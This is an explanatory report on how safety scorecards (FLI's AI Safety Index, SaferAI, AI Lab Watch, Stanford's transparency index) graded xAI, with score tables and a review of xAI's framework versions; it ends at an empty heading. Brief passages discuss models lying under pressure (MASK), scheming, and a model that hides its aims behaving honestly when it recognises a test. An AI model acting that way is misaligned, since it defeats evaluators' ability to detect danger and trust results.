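# How safety scorecards have rated xAI, and how xAI has responded

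## What is xAI, and who publishes safety scorecards?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Grok, a family of AI models for text, images and video. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023. Since 2024 outside groups have published scorecards that compare xAI with other AI developers on safety, which means roughly how well each company finds and limits the serious harm its models could do. Four of these scorecards have rated xAI: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition; the ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit; AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that one researcher ran; and the Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford University. xAI has done badly on all of them.

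### The company

xAI has changed its owner once and its name twice in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported on February 2 that Musk's rocket company had bought it. Five months later the company's account on the social network X announced a new name, SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, recorded. In October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The scorecards list the company as xAI, and its own safety documents still carried that name in the summer of 2026, so xAI remains the least confusing thing to call it.

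In 2025, xAI had more than 1,200 employees, revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It runs X through a subsidiary and now also owns the coding tool Cursor.

xAI also counts as a frontier developer, one of the few companies whose models come close to the most capable in the world. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely watched ranking of model ability, and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. The same article quoted a portfolio manager who doubted that Musk had really caught up, and OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models. Still, the ranking explains why raters include xAI, since the Future of Life Institute picks companies largely by their models' standing on a public leaderboard and by whether they keep investing in more capable systems.

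The low marks look odd given Musk's history. Fortune (2025) noted that he has publicly described AI as an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. In its mission statement, xAI promises "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development."

### The documents and tests that raters examine

A safety framework is a company's published rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published examples, including xAI's under its earlier title, Risk Management Framework. xAI (2025) was using the current title, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, by the end of December 2025. The current version took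 effect on June 30, 2026, and covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people (xAI, 2026).

Most frameworks depend on thresholds, which are test results or capability levels at which the framework requires some action. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through a key step in making a pathogen, it will keep the model from the public until it has added stronger safeguards. How firmly a threshold binds the company depends on who decides whether a model has reached it and what evidence they use. xAI has committed to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. When deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers evidence beyond the test scores, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make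 the model misbehave. The final decision is therefore an overall judgment that outsiders will find hard to check. Other companies have a similar problem, and the Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds more measurable.

The test scores come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some are sets of questions, and others are practical tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer system. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare what people can do with and without the model's help. All of these depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, because a careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless. xAI is one of four developers that have said their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help in making biological weapons,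 according to a forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. A developer that says this has to rely on its safeguards, since it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

Developers normally report these tests in a model card, sometimes called a system card, which accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Raters can easily see when a card is missing. xAI published no card when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its representatives did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed.

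xAI had promised more than that. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually shortened to the Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges that AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to publish safety frameworks, to disclose what their models can do and which uses are inappropriate, and to be open about how they assess risk. xAI signed alongside the other leading developers, so a rater who marks it down for a thin framework or an absent model card is measuring it partly against its own pledge. The pledges did have an effect on the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, count twelve companies that published frameworks following the summit, although the earliest frameworks are older than the summit itself.

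### The raters

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, with AI as its main concern. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. It published the first AI Safety Index in December 2024, and the index covers more of a company's conduct than any of the other scorecards. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. An indicator is one item of evidence, for instance whether a company has made public its whistleblowing policy, the rules that protect staff who report safety concerns. The indicators fall into six domains:

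- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, the institute's name for preparing to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The Future of Life Institute also emails each company a questionnaire, the index survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then read the evidence and give letter grades from A to F. Each expert grades only the domains he or she knows, and decides how much each indicator within a domain should count. The experts don't grade individual indicators. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain scores to get an overall grade. It keeps each expert's grades confidential. Letter grades are easy for the press to report. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named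 xAI in its headline among the companies with some of the worst grades possible. The panel received its evidence on June 3, 2026, four weeks before xAI's current framework took effect, so it presumably graded an older version.

SaferAI focuses more narrowly on how companies manage risk. Siméon Campos founded it, and most of its money comes from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). Its first ratings, in October 2024, gave six companies a score out of five for their red-teaming, threat analysis and plans for reducing risk. Since then SaferAI has turned to assessing what each company commits to do in its published framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover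 how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and who in the company is responsible for them. SaferAI updated its ratings as recently as July 2026.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, without funding or institutional backing. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks and collected public information on whether they were taking them. The July 2025 version sorted these actions into seven weighted categories and gave each company an overall percentage score. Risk assessment counted for 27 percent of the total, preventing models from scheming (pretending to share their developers' aims while working against them) for 21 percent, and planning for only 6 percent. Stein-Perlman chose the weights by judgment. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and he saw the site mainly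 as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37 percent would mean. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and its scores have been out of date since.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the first edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. Researchers check whether a developer has made public each of 100 kinds of information about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Points depend on disclosure rather than the quality of a company's practices, so a company can earn them by openly describing a poor practice. Because safety is only part of what the index covers, it is the least direct of the four scorecards as evidence of how xAI handles severe risks.

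The scorecards also draw on one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel does the grading. It takes part of its record of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, and some of its evidence on current harms from benchmarks by the Stanford center that runs the transparency index. Four low marks for xAI are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they would be if the scorecards were fully independent.

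### Why private groups do the grading

When SaferAI released its first ratings, Campos told Chow that they were meant to "fill a hole for as long as we don't have governments" making such assessments. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the AI industry. Campos thought that AI was developing faster than the management of its risks, and hoped that public ratings would press companies to borrow methods from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings because he thought companies should not assess themselves.

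Governments have since filled some of the gap. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject. The Future of Life Institute now gives its experts a summary of the relevant provisions. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into companies' reporting requirements. xAI has responded by taking much of the vocabulary of its 2026 framework from the European code. But these rules mostly require companies to document and report things. They do not produce a public comparison of companies, so nonprofits, academics and, for a while, Stein-Perlman have continued to provide one. Companies have meanwhile loosened some of their voluntary promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system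 had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

Private raters lack a regulator's power to enter a company's offices, demand its test results or fine it for silence. They rely on what a company publishes, what journalists and whistleblowers reveal, and what the company chooses to tell them. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to take official reports as truthful, and that it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. Campos similarly said that SaferAI first gave xAI the lowest possible score because the company had published almost nothing about managing risk. A survey therefore lets a secretive company supply evidence that a rater could not otherwise get.

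xAI took that chance at first. It answered the index survey for the first three editions, while its ratings from the institute and from the other groups stayed low. In 2026 it sent no answers, for the first time, and its overall grade in the index fell to an F.

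## What grades has the Future of Life Institute given xAI?

xAI has never got better than a D overall in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave it a D- in December 2024, a D in July 2025, another D in December 2025 and an F in July 2026. The index has come out in December before, but on December 2, 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition as its latest, so the F is xAI's current grade.

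### How the panel arrives at a grade

Future of Life Institute staff sort their evidence into grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, they write down what it covers, why it matters and what each company has done, much of it in tables. In the July 2025 edition, the table for dangerous-capability evaluations has a row for each kind of danger and a column for each company. In the row for biological and chemical risks, Anthropic's cell lists ten tests, with page references to its system card. xAI's cell, for its model Grok 3, contains only the word "None."

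Each sheet also includes a grading scale, so that reviewers hold companies to the same standard. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the scale for risk assessment gave an F to a company that had not seriously engaged in the work, a D to one whose assessments were too weak to gauge its risks, and a C to one that had made a serious effort with notable limitations. An A required a detailed understanding of all the risks from the company's systems, along with outside verification. The standards are absolute, so every company could in principle get an A, though none has yet finished above a C+ overall.

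Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, so one might base a governance grade mostly on whistleblower protections while another looks mainly at the company's legal structure. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a D- is worth 0.7. A company therefore loses more than twice as many points falling from a D- to an F as it does falling from a D to a D-.

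The Future of Life Institute then averages the scores, first within each domain and then across the six domains. In December 2025 it gave xAI domain scores of 1.18, 0.57, 1.50, 0.40, 1.20 and 2.20, which average to the published score of 1.17. Each domain counts equally, however many indicators it contains. In 2026 information sharing had ten indicators and existential safety had four, but a one-point gain in either domain's score would raise the overall score by the same amount.

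The institute appears to convert each score to the highest letter grade whose value it reaches, without rounding up. In December 2025, DeepSeek got a D for a score of 1.02, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98. Any score below 0.7 is an F, so an F does not always mean a score of 0. xAI got an F for existential safety in December 2025 with a score of 0.40, so at least one reviewer must have graded it higher than an F. In the first two editions, xAI scored exactly 0 for risk assessment, which means every reviewer who graded that domain gave it an F.

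### xAI's results

The table shows xAI's results in all four editions, with the highest and lowest overall scores for comparison. Domain scores are in parentheses after the letter grades. The institute published only letter grades for July 2026.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D- | D | D | F |
| Overall score | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
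| Rank | 5th of 6 | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.18) | D- |
| Current harms | D (1.00) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.57) | F |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |
| Existential safety | F (0.35) | F (0.23) | F (0.40) | F |
| Governance and accountability | F (0.57) | C- (1.85) | D (1.20) | F |
| Information sharing | C (2.23) | C+ (2.30) | C (2.20) | D |
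| Highest overall score | 2.13 (Anthropic) | 2.64 (Anthropic) | 2.67 (Anthropic) | 2.66 (Anthropic) |
| Lowest overall score | 0.65 (Meta) | 0.37 (DeepSeek) | 0.98 (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.33 (Mistral) |

Information sharing, which the institute called Transparency and Communication in 2024, was xAI's best domain in each of the first three editions, usually by a wide margin. xAI has received an F in existential safety every time, but that grade is common. Five of the eight companies failed that domain in December 2025, and six of the nine failed it in July 2026, when the highest grade was a D+.

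xAI's fourth place in 2025 was less secure than it sounds. In December of that year five companies finished within 0.19 points of one another, from xAI at 1.17 down to Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. Google DeepMind, in third place, was 0.91 points ahead of xAI. A company in that pack could lose several places by slipping a little, and xAI slipped a lot. Its distance from Anthropic, the leader in every edition, had grown slowly from 1.38 points in 2024 to 1.50 in December 2025. By July 2026 it was 2.01.

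The institute also lists each company's recent progress. In December 2025 it credited xAI with publishing a safety framework. In July 2026 it listed no progress for xAI or for DeepSeek and Mistral, the two companies ranked below xAI. That month the panel mainly criticized xAI for gaps in its testing, non-binding thresholds, the lack of a visible safety team, and reports that people had used Grok to make sexualized images, including of minors.

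### How much one domain can decide

With only six domains, one unusually good or bad result can determine a company's letter grade or rank. This happened to xAI in the first edition, in 2024. Its scores, in the order of the table, were 0, 1.00, 0.35, 0.35, 0.57 and 2.23, for an average of 0.75. The 2.23 was for Transparency and Communication and made up about half of all the points xAI earned. Its average across the other five domains was 0.45, which is an F.

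Meta finished last that year with an overall score of 0.65, and its results were nearly the reverse of xAI's. It got a 0 in Transparency and Communication, partly because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed extreme risks from AI. Meta averaged 0.80 over the other five domains, so xAI would have finished last without Transparency and Communication.

xAI's 2.23 was in fact the highest score in the domain, ahead of 2.17 for the Chinese company Zhipu AI and 1.63 for Anthropic. The reviewers praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and for speaking openly about extreme risks. The institute also took one grade step off the domain grade of any company that did not engage with its survey, and xAI had answered the questions. These are real merits, but they have more to do with what the company says than with how it tests or controls its models. In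 the domains that deal with testing, frameworks and planning for more powerful AI, xAI had almost nothing to grade in 2024.

The same domain lowered xAI's overall score in 2026, when its information-sharing grade dropped from a C to a D. That is a loss of 1.0 on the grade-point scale, a sixth of which, 0.17, comes off the overall score. Had the grade stayed at a C, xAI would have scored about 0.82 instead of 0.65 and received a D- instead of an F.

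That figure is approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. A D could be anything from 1.0 to just under 1.3. If xAI had kept its exact December score of 2.20, its total would have been between 0.80 and 0.85. Even with the lowest possible C and the highest possible D, the total would be about 0.77, so the conclusion holds. xAI's rank would not have changed, though, since Alibaba Cloud in sixth place had 0.87.

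xAI missed a D- by only 0.05 overall. An extra 0.3 points in any one domain would have covered that, which is roughly the difference between a D and a D+. For this reason the letter exaggerates how close to the bottom of the scale the company has moved since 2024, when it had a D- with 0.75. The fall of 0.52 since December 2025 is more informative than the letter, and a C for information sharing would have made up only about a third of it.

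### Changes at xAI and changes in the index

The institute has changed the companies it grades, the indicators and the panel between editions, so not every change in xAI's scores comes from something xAI did.

The institute has added one company in each new edition, and each newcomer finished last in its first appearance: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. These additions made xAI's place look better, at least at first. Only six companies have been in all four editions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, which the later editions list as Z.ai. Among those six, xAI ranked fifth, then fourth twice, and then last. Its overall place in July 2026 was seventh of nine, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

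The indicators changed most between the first two editions, when the institute cut them from 42 to 33. xAI's score rose by 0.48 over the same period. The scores of the other Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also rose by an average of 0.48. Some of xAI's gain presumably came from the new set of indicators or a change in the graders.

Safety frameworks and governance account for most of xAI's rise in July 2025. Its score for safety frameworks went from 0.35 to 1.50, which added 0.19 to the overall score. This is clearly because xAI had no published framework when the panel graded it in 2024 and had released a draft by the next edition. Its governance score went from 0.57 to 1.85, which added 0.21, but the cause is less clear. The institute had moved lobbying on AI safety laws from Transparency and Communication into governance, where the reviewers gave it a lot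 of weight and again credited Musk's support for SB 1047.

In December 2025 the institute moved policy engagement back to information sharing, and xAI's governance score fell to 1.20. Musk's position on the bill had not changed in the meantime. Moving the indicator probably explains part of the rise and fall in governance, but not all of it. If it explained everything, xAI's information sharing score should have dropped when the indicator left and recovered when it came back, but it stayed between 2.20 and 2.30 throughout.

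xAI's overall score barely moved between July and December 2025, from 1.23 to 1.17. The other six companies in both editions all improved, though, and xAI was the only one to fall. The small change also hides two large ones. In risk assessment xAI went from 0 to 1.18, its biggest gain in any domain between those editions. This reflects something the company did, since it had begun to publish more about its testing. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the institute's announcement of the edition on December 2, 2025, mentioned "incremental improvements in areas such as Risk Assessment" across the industry.

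The current harms score fell from 1.50 to 0.57, which offset most of the gain. Between the two editions, the institute had switched from grading Grok 3 to grading Grok 4, and it had replaced two tests of how well models resist attacks with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The published scores don't show how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the tests. The reviewers singled out Grok's very poor result on Stanford's AIR benchmark, which measures models against government rules and company policies. Both editions included that benchmark, so at least some of the drop probably came from the model.

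xAI's most important grade change was its fall to an F in July 2026, when the index changed relatively little. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from December and added two to the current harms category, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. xAI already had an F in that category, with a score of 0.57, so even a zero would have lowered its total by less than 0.10. The new indicators can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the fall.

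The panel has also changed, though more slowly than the indicators. It had seven members in 2024, six in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. Four people have served throughout: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Between the last two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. Individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can tell how any panelist graded xAI.

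If four people grade a domain, replacing a reviewer who would have given xAI a C with one who gives it an F lowers the domain score by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08. The same change would have to happen in all six domains to produce the whole fall of 0.52, which is hard to believe given how few reviewers changed.

Other companies' scores also help show whether the grading became harsher. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lost points, but no more than 0.07 each. Meta gained 0.22 and moved from sixth place to fourth. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, Z.ai lost 0.24 and DeepSeek lost 0.55, slightly more than xAI. The panel may have become stricter toward companies that publish little, or those companies may have stood still while the reviewers' expectations rose. Either would explain some of xAI's fall. But xAI lost more than twice as much as Z.ai,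 even though xAI had a published framework and some test results, while Z.ai and DeepSeek had no framework.

The letter grades also show roughly where xAI lost points. Information sharing fell from 2.20 to a D, a loss of between 0.9 and 1.2. Governance fell from 1.20 to an F, a loss of at least 0.5 and possibly the full 1.20. Together these two domains account for between 44 and 76 percent of the total fall. Risk assessment and safety frameworks each lost less than half a point, and in both xAI still did better in July 2026 than in December 2024, even though its overall score was lower. Information sharing and governance were also the domains in which the survey counted most directly, through an indicator for answering it and through what xAI had told the institute about its whistleblowing policy. xAI did not answer the survey in 2026.

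## How did SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and Stanford score xAI?

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and Stanford have all given xAI low scores, but they measured different things, so their scores can't be compared directly.

These scores also can't be converted into the AI Safety Index's letter grades. In July 2025 SaferAI gave xAI 18 percent and the index's panel gave it a D. SaferAI marks more strictly than most schools, where 18 percent would be far below a D. Its top company got 35 percent, and in its study of twelve companies later that year, 18 percent was the median.

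| Rater and date | xAI's score | Other companies | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 0 out of 5 | xAI was last of six | Risk management, judged from everything the company had published |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 18% | Highest 35% (Anthropic) | Commitments in xAI's draft framework |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 16% | 8% to 34%, median 18% | Commitments in xAI's August 2025 framework |
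| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 28% for sharing risk information, 0% for planning | Overall, Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% | Actions to reduce extreme risks |
| Stanford, December 2025 | 14 out of 100 | Average 40, highest 95 | Facts disclosed about Grok 3 |

In October 2024 xAI had no safety framework, and Chow called it the worst offender among the six companies. At the time, SaferAI counted everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers. It has since narrowed its scope to frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives two reasons. A framework is a commitment about how a company will behave, while a model card may only record what it did once. Large companies also publish much more than small ones, which could raise their scores. xAI's score therefore went from 0 out of 5 to 18 percent partly because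 SaferAI changed its method and partly because xAI published its first framework.

### The four versions of xAI's framework

xAI's first attempt at a framework was a draft dated February 20, 2025. xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to models that it had not yet started to develop. It covered two kinds of risk: malicious use, meaning that someone uses Grok to build weapons of mass destruction or to attack critical infrastructure, and loss of control over the model itself. For malicious use, xAI concentrated on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

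The draft listed example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and xAI left the real ones for later. Under the draft, xAI's safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's results stayed within the thresholds. Some of the examples were surprisingly strict. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, the example threshold was 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and the best AI models had already reached 35.4 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the example was 30 percent and the leading model had scored 35 percent. By xAI's own reference figures, existing models had exceeded four of the six example thresholds. A competitive model could have stayed within the thresholds only if its safeguards stopped it from answering.

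xAI also made some firm promises in the draft. It would have both its own staff and qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards. It intended to make one person responsible for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it learned of an imminent threat, it would notify the police immediately. And it planned to publish an updated version within three months.

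The updated version took six. On August 20, xAI (2025) published the framework that Stelling and colleagues went on to score. It had removed all six of the example thresholds for dangerous knowledge and skills, although it still listed most of the tests. Two numbers remained:

- Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set about biology and chemistry, which xAI had built with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
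- Grok had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when someone pressures it to lie.

The change matters because limiting what a model can do is a different safeguard from limiting what it will answer. The draft's approach would have treated a very capable model as a warning sign in itself, while the August version allowed any level of capability as long as the model usually refused to help with biological and chemical weapons and passed the honesty test.

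There was no threshold for hacking. xAI wrote that its models were still worse than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks, so it was relying on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous month, exceeded the hacking thresholds in the draft.

The strongest part of the August framework was its plan to keep xAI's models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with SecureBio, the research organization RAND, the American standards agency NIST and a consortium of biological engineers to identify five steps at which an attacker might need help. The steps are planning an attack, getting around supply controls, acquiring materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the laboratory work. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and make Grok decline to answer. xAI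 also trains its models to refuse harmful requests and gives them standing instructions to do so.

Four months later, xAI revised the document to comply with a new California law on frontier AI. The December 30, 2025 version kept both numerical thresholds and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It also added a requirement that the people responsible for particular risks carry out periodic audits. xAI named a few of its security measures for the first time, such as encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

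In the June 30, 2026 version, xAI added harmful manipulation as a risk area and promised a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year. It now plans for attacks by insiders and state-backed hackers, whereas earlier versions mentioned only a "motivated non-state actor." xAI also dropped a passage that allowed it to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed a risk that a test had identified. It acknowledges that frontier models can already give hackers meaningful help, a major change from its position ten months earlier.

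But the June version contains no numerical thresholds and doesn't name the tests. It refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, and it describes what xAI does about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not about manipulation. It also drops xAI's earlier promise that employees could report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation. An outsider could at least have checked the old numerical threshold for honesty by running the test, but it's hard to see how anyone could check whether xAI has kept to the new thresholds.

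### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers which dangers the company considers and how well it understands the ways they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had gone too far.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards and the checks on whether they work.
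- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the company never mentions the subject, and 25 percent means it gives limited information. Words such as "may" earn less than "will." Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. For each score, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons, the passages they relied on and a suggested improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

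The criteria describe an ideal that no company comes close to meeting. A hypothetical company that matched the best commitment anyone has made on each criterion would score only 51 percent.

| | xAI | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
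| Risk governance | 16% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% | 51% |

xAI tied with the chipmaker NVIDIA for eighth place, so it was below the middle of the group but well clear of the bottom. It beat the median under two headings and came last of all twelve companies in risk treatment. With a median score there, xAI would have reached 20 percent overall, level with Google DeepMind.

The August framework also scored two points lower than the draft, for which SaferAI had given xAI 18 percent in July. The drop is small, and Anthropic and Meta each lost one point over the same period, but Stelling and colleagues identify changes in wording that cost xAI credit. xAI had promised to have outsiders attack Grok's safeguards, but now mentioned only the possibility of giving outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also said it would notify the police immediately,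 but now wrote that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. xAI published no explanation for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more discretion.

### Where xAI did relatively well

xAI's best result under risk identification was for risk modeling, which means working out step by step how a danger could turn into actual harm. It got 31 percent, second only to Meta's 41 percent. Stelling and colleagues considered its five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon the best practice in the industry.

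A closer look at that 31 percent shows how strict the scoring is. SaferAI split risk modeling into three parts:

- Publishing risk models counted for 40 percent, and xAI got half marks. Its five steps covered only one route to one kind of weapon, and the researchers thought they read more like a list of places to intervene than a chain of events. xAI had published nothing similar for cyberattacks or loss of control. It called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify."
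- The method for building the models counted for another 40 percent, and xAI got 2 percent, because it never described one.
- Outside validation counted for the remaining 20 percent. Here too xAI got half marks, for naming the organizations it had worked with, although none of them had formally approved the result.

These add up to 20 + 0.8 + 10, or about 31 percent of the available credit, for a practice that led the industry. SaferAI's scores are therefore much better for comparing companies or finding gaps than for judging whether a company has passed or failed.

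xAI scored lower on the rest of risk identification. It got 50 percent for the range of risks it covered and zero on explaining why it had left out others, such as AI systems that manipulate people or automate AI research. It also got zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, where no company scored above 10 percent.

Under risk analysis, xAI got half marks for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. These are unusually specific, since most companies write only of "severe" harm. But xAI never said how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held a model back, and it gave no comparable figures for loss of control.

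SaferAI gave xAI little credit for its two numerical thresholds. It wants a company to define one measurement that shows when a model has become dangerous and another that shows whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. For example, a company might say that once a model beats expert virologists on a test, its filters must stop attackers 99 percent of the time. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted answers mixes the two, because a model might pass by knowing little about biology or by knowing a lot and refusing to share it. Stelling and colleagues also found no justification for either number, and gave xAI 10 percent for quantitative thresholds.

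Stein-Perlman criticized the honesty threshold more harshly. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he wrote that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment," the danger that a powerful model pursues aims of its own. A model that lies under pressure 49 percent of the time would pass, which is an odd standard for a company that advertises its models as truth-seeking. Even a much lower limit could miss a model that was hiding its aims, because such a model would have every reason to answer honestly if it recognized the test. xAI itself warns in the framework that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

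xAI got 50 percent for its policy on stopping when safeguards fail. It wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system that made a catastrophe much more likely, and the two thresholds limited which models it could release. But it had set no point at which it would stop developing a model, and it was not obliged to shut anything down.

### Where xAI did badly

xAI's score of 5 percent for risk treatment comes mostly from silence. The clearest case is containment, SaferAI's word for the security measures that stop thieves from copying a model. A stolen model is beyond the reach of its developer's filters and monitoring, so every other safeguard depends on containment to some extent.

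The August framework's only claim about containment was that xAI had put in place "appropriate information security standards" that were good enough to stop a motivated thief without a government's backing. SaferAI gave xAI 25 percent for this as a goal, under risk analysis. Under risk treatment, SaferAI looked for the measures themselves, and xAI had named none. xAI scored 0 percent for defining its measures, for showing that they were sufficient and for having an outsider verify them. The only other company to score 0 percent for containment was the South Korean firm Naver. Amazon, which gave nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, scored 74 percent.

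Containment accounts for a little over a sixth of the risk treatment score. If xAI had matched Amazon on it, its risk treatment score would have been about 18 percent instead of 5, and its overall score about 19 percent instead of 16, which would have put it above the median. xAI may well have had good security all along, but SaferAI gives no credit for undisclosed measures. The measures xAI named in December 2025 and the security standards it added in June 2026 would probably earn it some of those points now.

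xAI did a little better on its safeguards against misuse, at 19 percent. It listed its training, instructions and filters but didn't describe them in detail or connect them to particular levels of danger. It got 0 percent for what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model isn't itself trying to cause harm. Most companies scored 10 percent or less on these, as nobody yet has a reliable method.

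SaferAI also gave xAI a score of zero for elicitation. Stelling and colleagues thought this was especially serious for xAI because it relied entirely on test scores to detect danger. If its testers failed to draw out a model's full capabilities, xAI had no other warning sign.

xAI scored 16 percent on governance. (Stelling and colleagues give 19 percent in one passage, but the component scores add up to 16.) Its highest marks were for company culture, which supplied more than a third of xAI's points despite being worth only a tenth of the governance score. It got 75 percent for letting employees report violations anonymously and protecting them from retaliation, and 50 percent for planning to survey staff about where AI was heading. The June 2026 framework no longer includes either commitment, so xAI would presumably lose much of that credit.

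xAI had almost no formal governance. It scored 0 percent for board oversight, for a committee of managers responsible for risk and for an executive in charge of it. Those failings are common, and the median company also scored 0 for the committee and the executive. xAI's 10 percent for how it decides whether to release a model was more unusual, since nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent on that criterion, making it one of the easiest on the list. xAI had two thresholds for release, but it also reserved the right to weigh a model's benefits against a bad test result, and never said who would do this.

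All of these scores rely on what companies say they will do, so a company could get a high score for promises it later breaks. Stelling and colleagues use xAI as their example of this problem, because it released Grok 4 without a model card after writing in its framework about sharing test results.

### What the index's panel made of the framework

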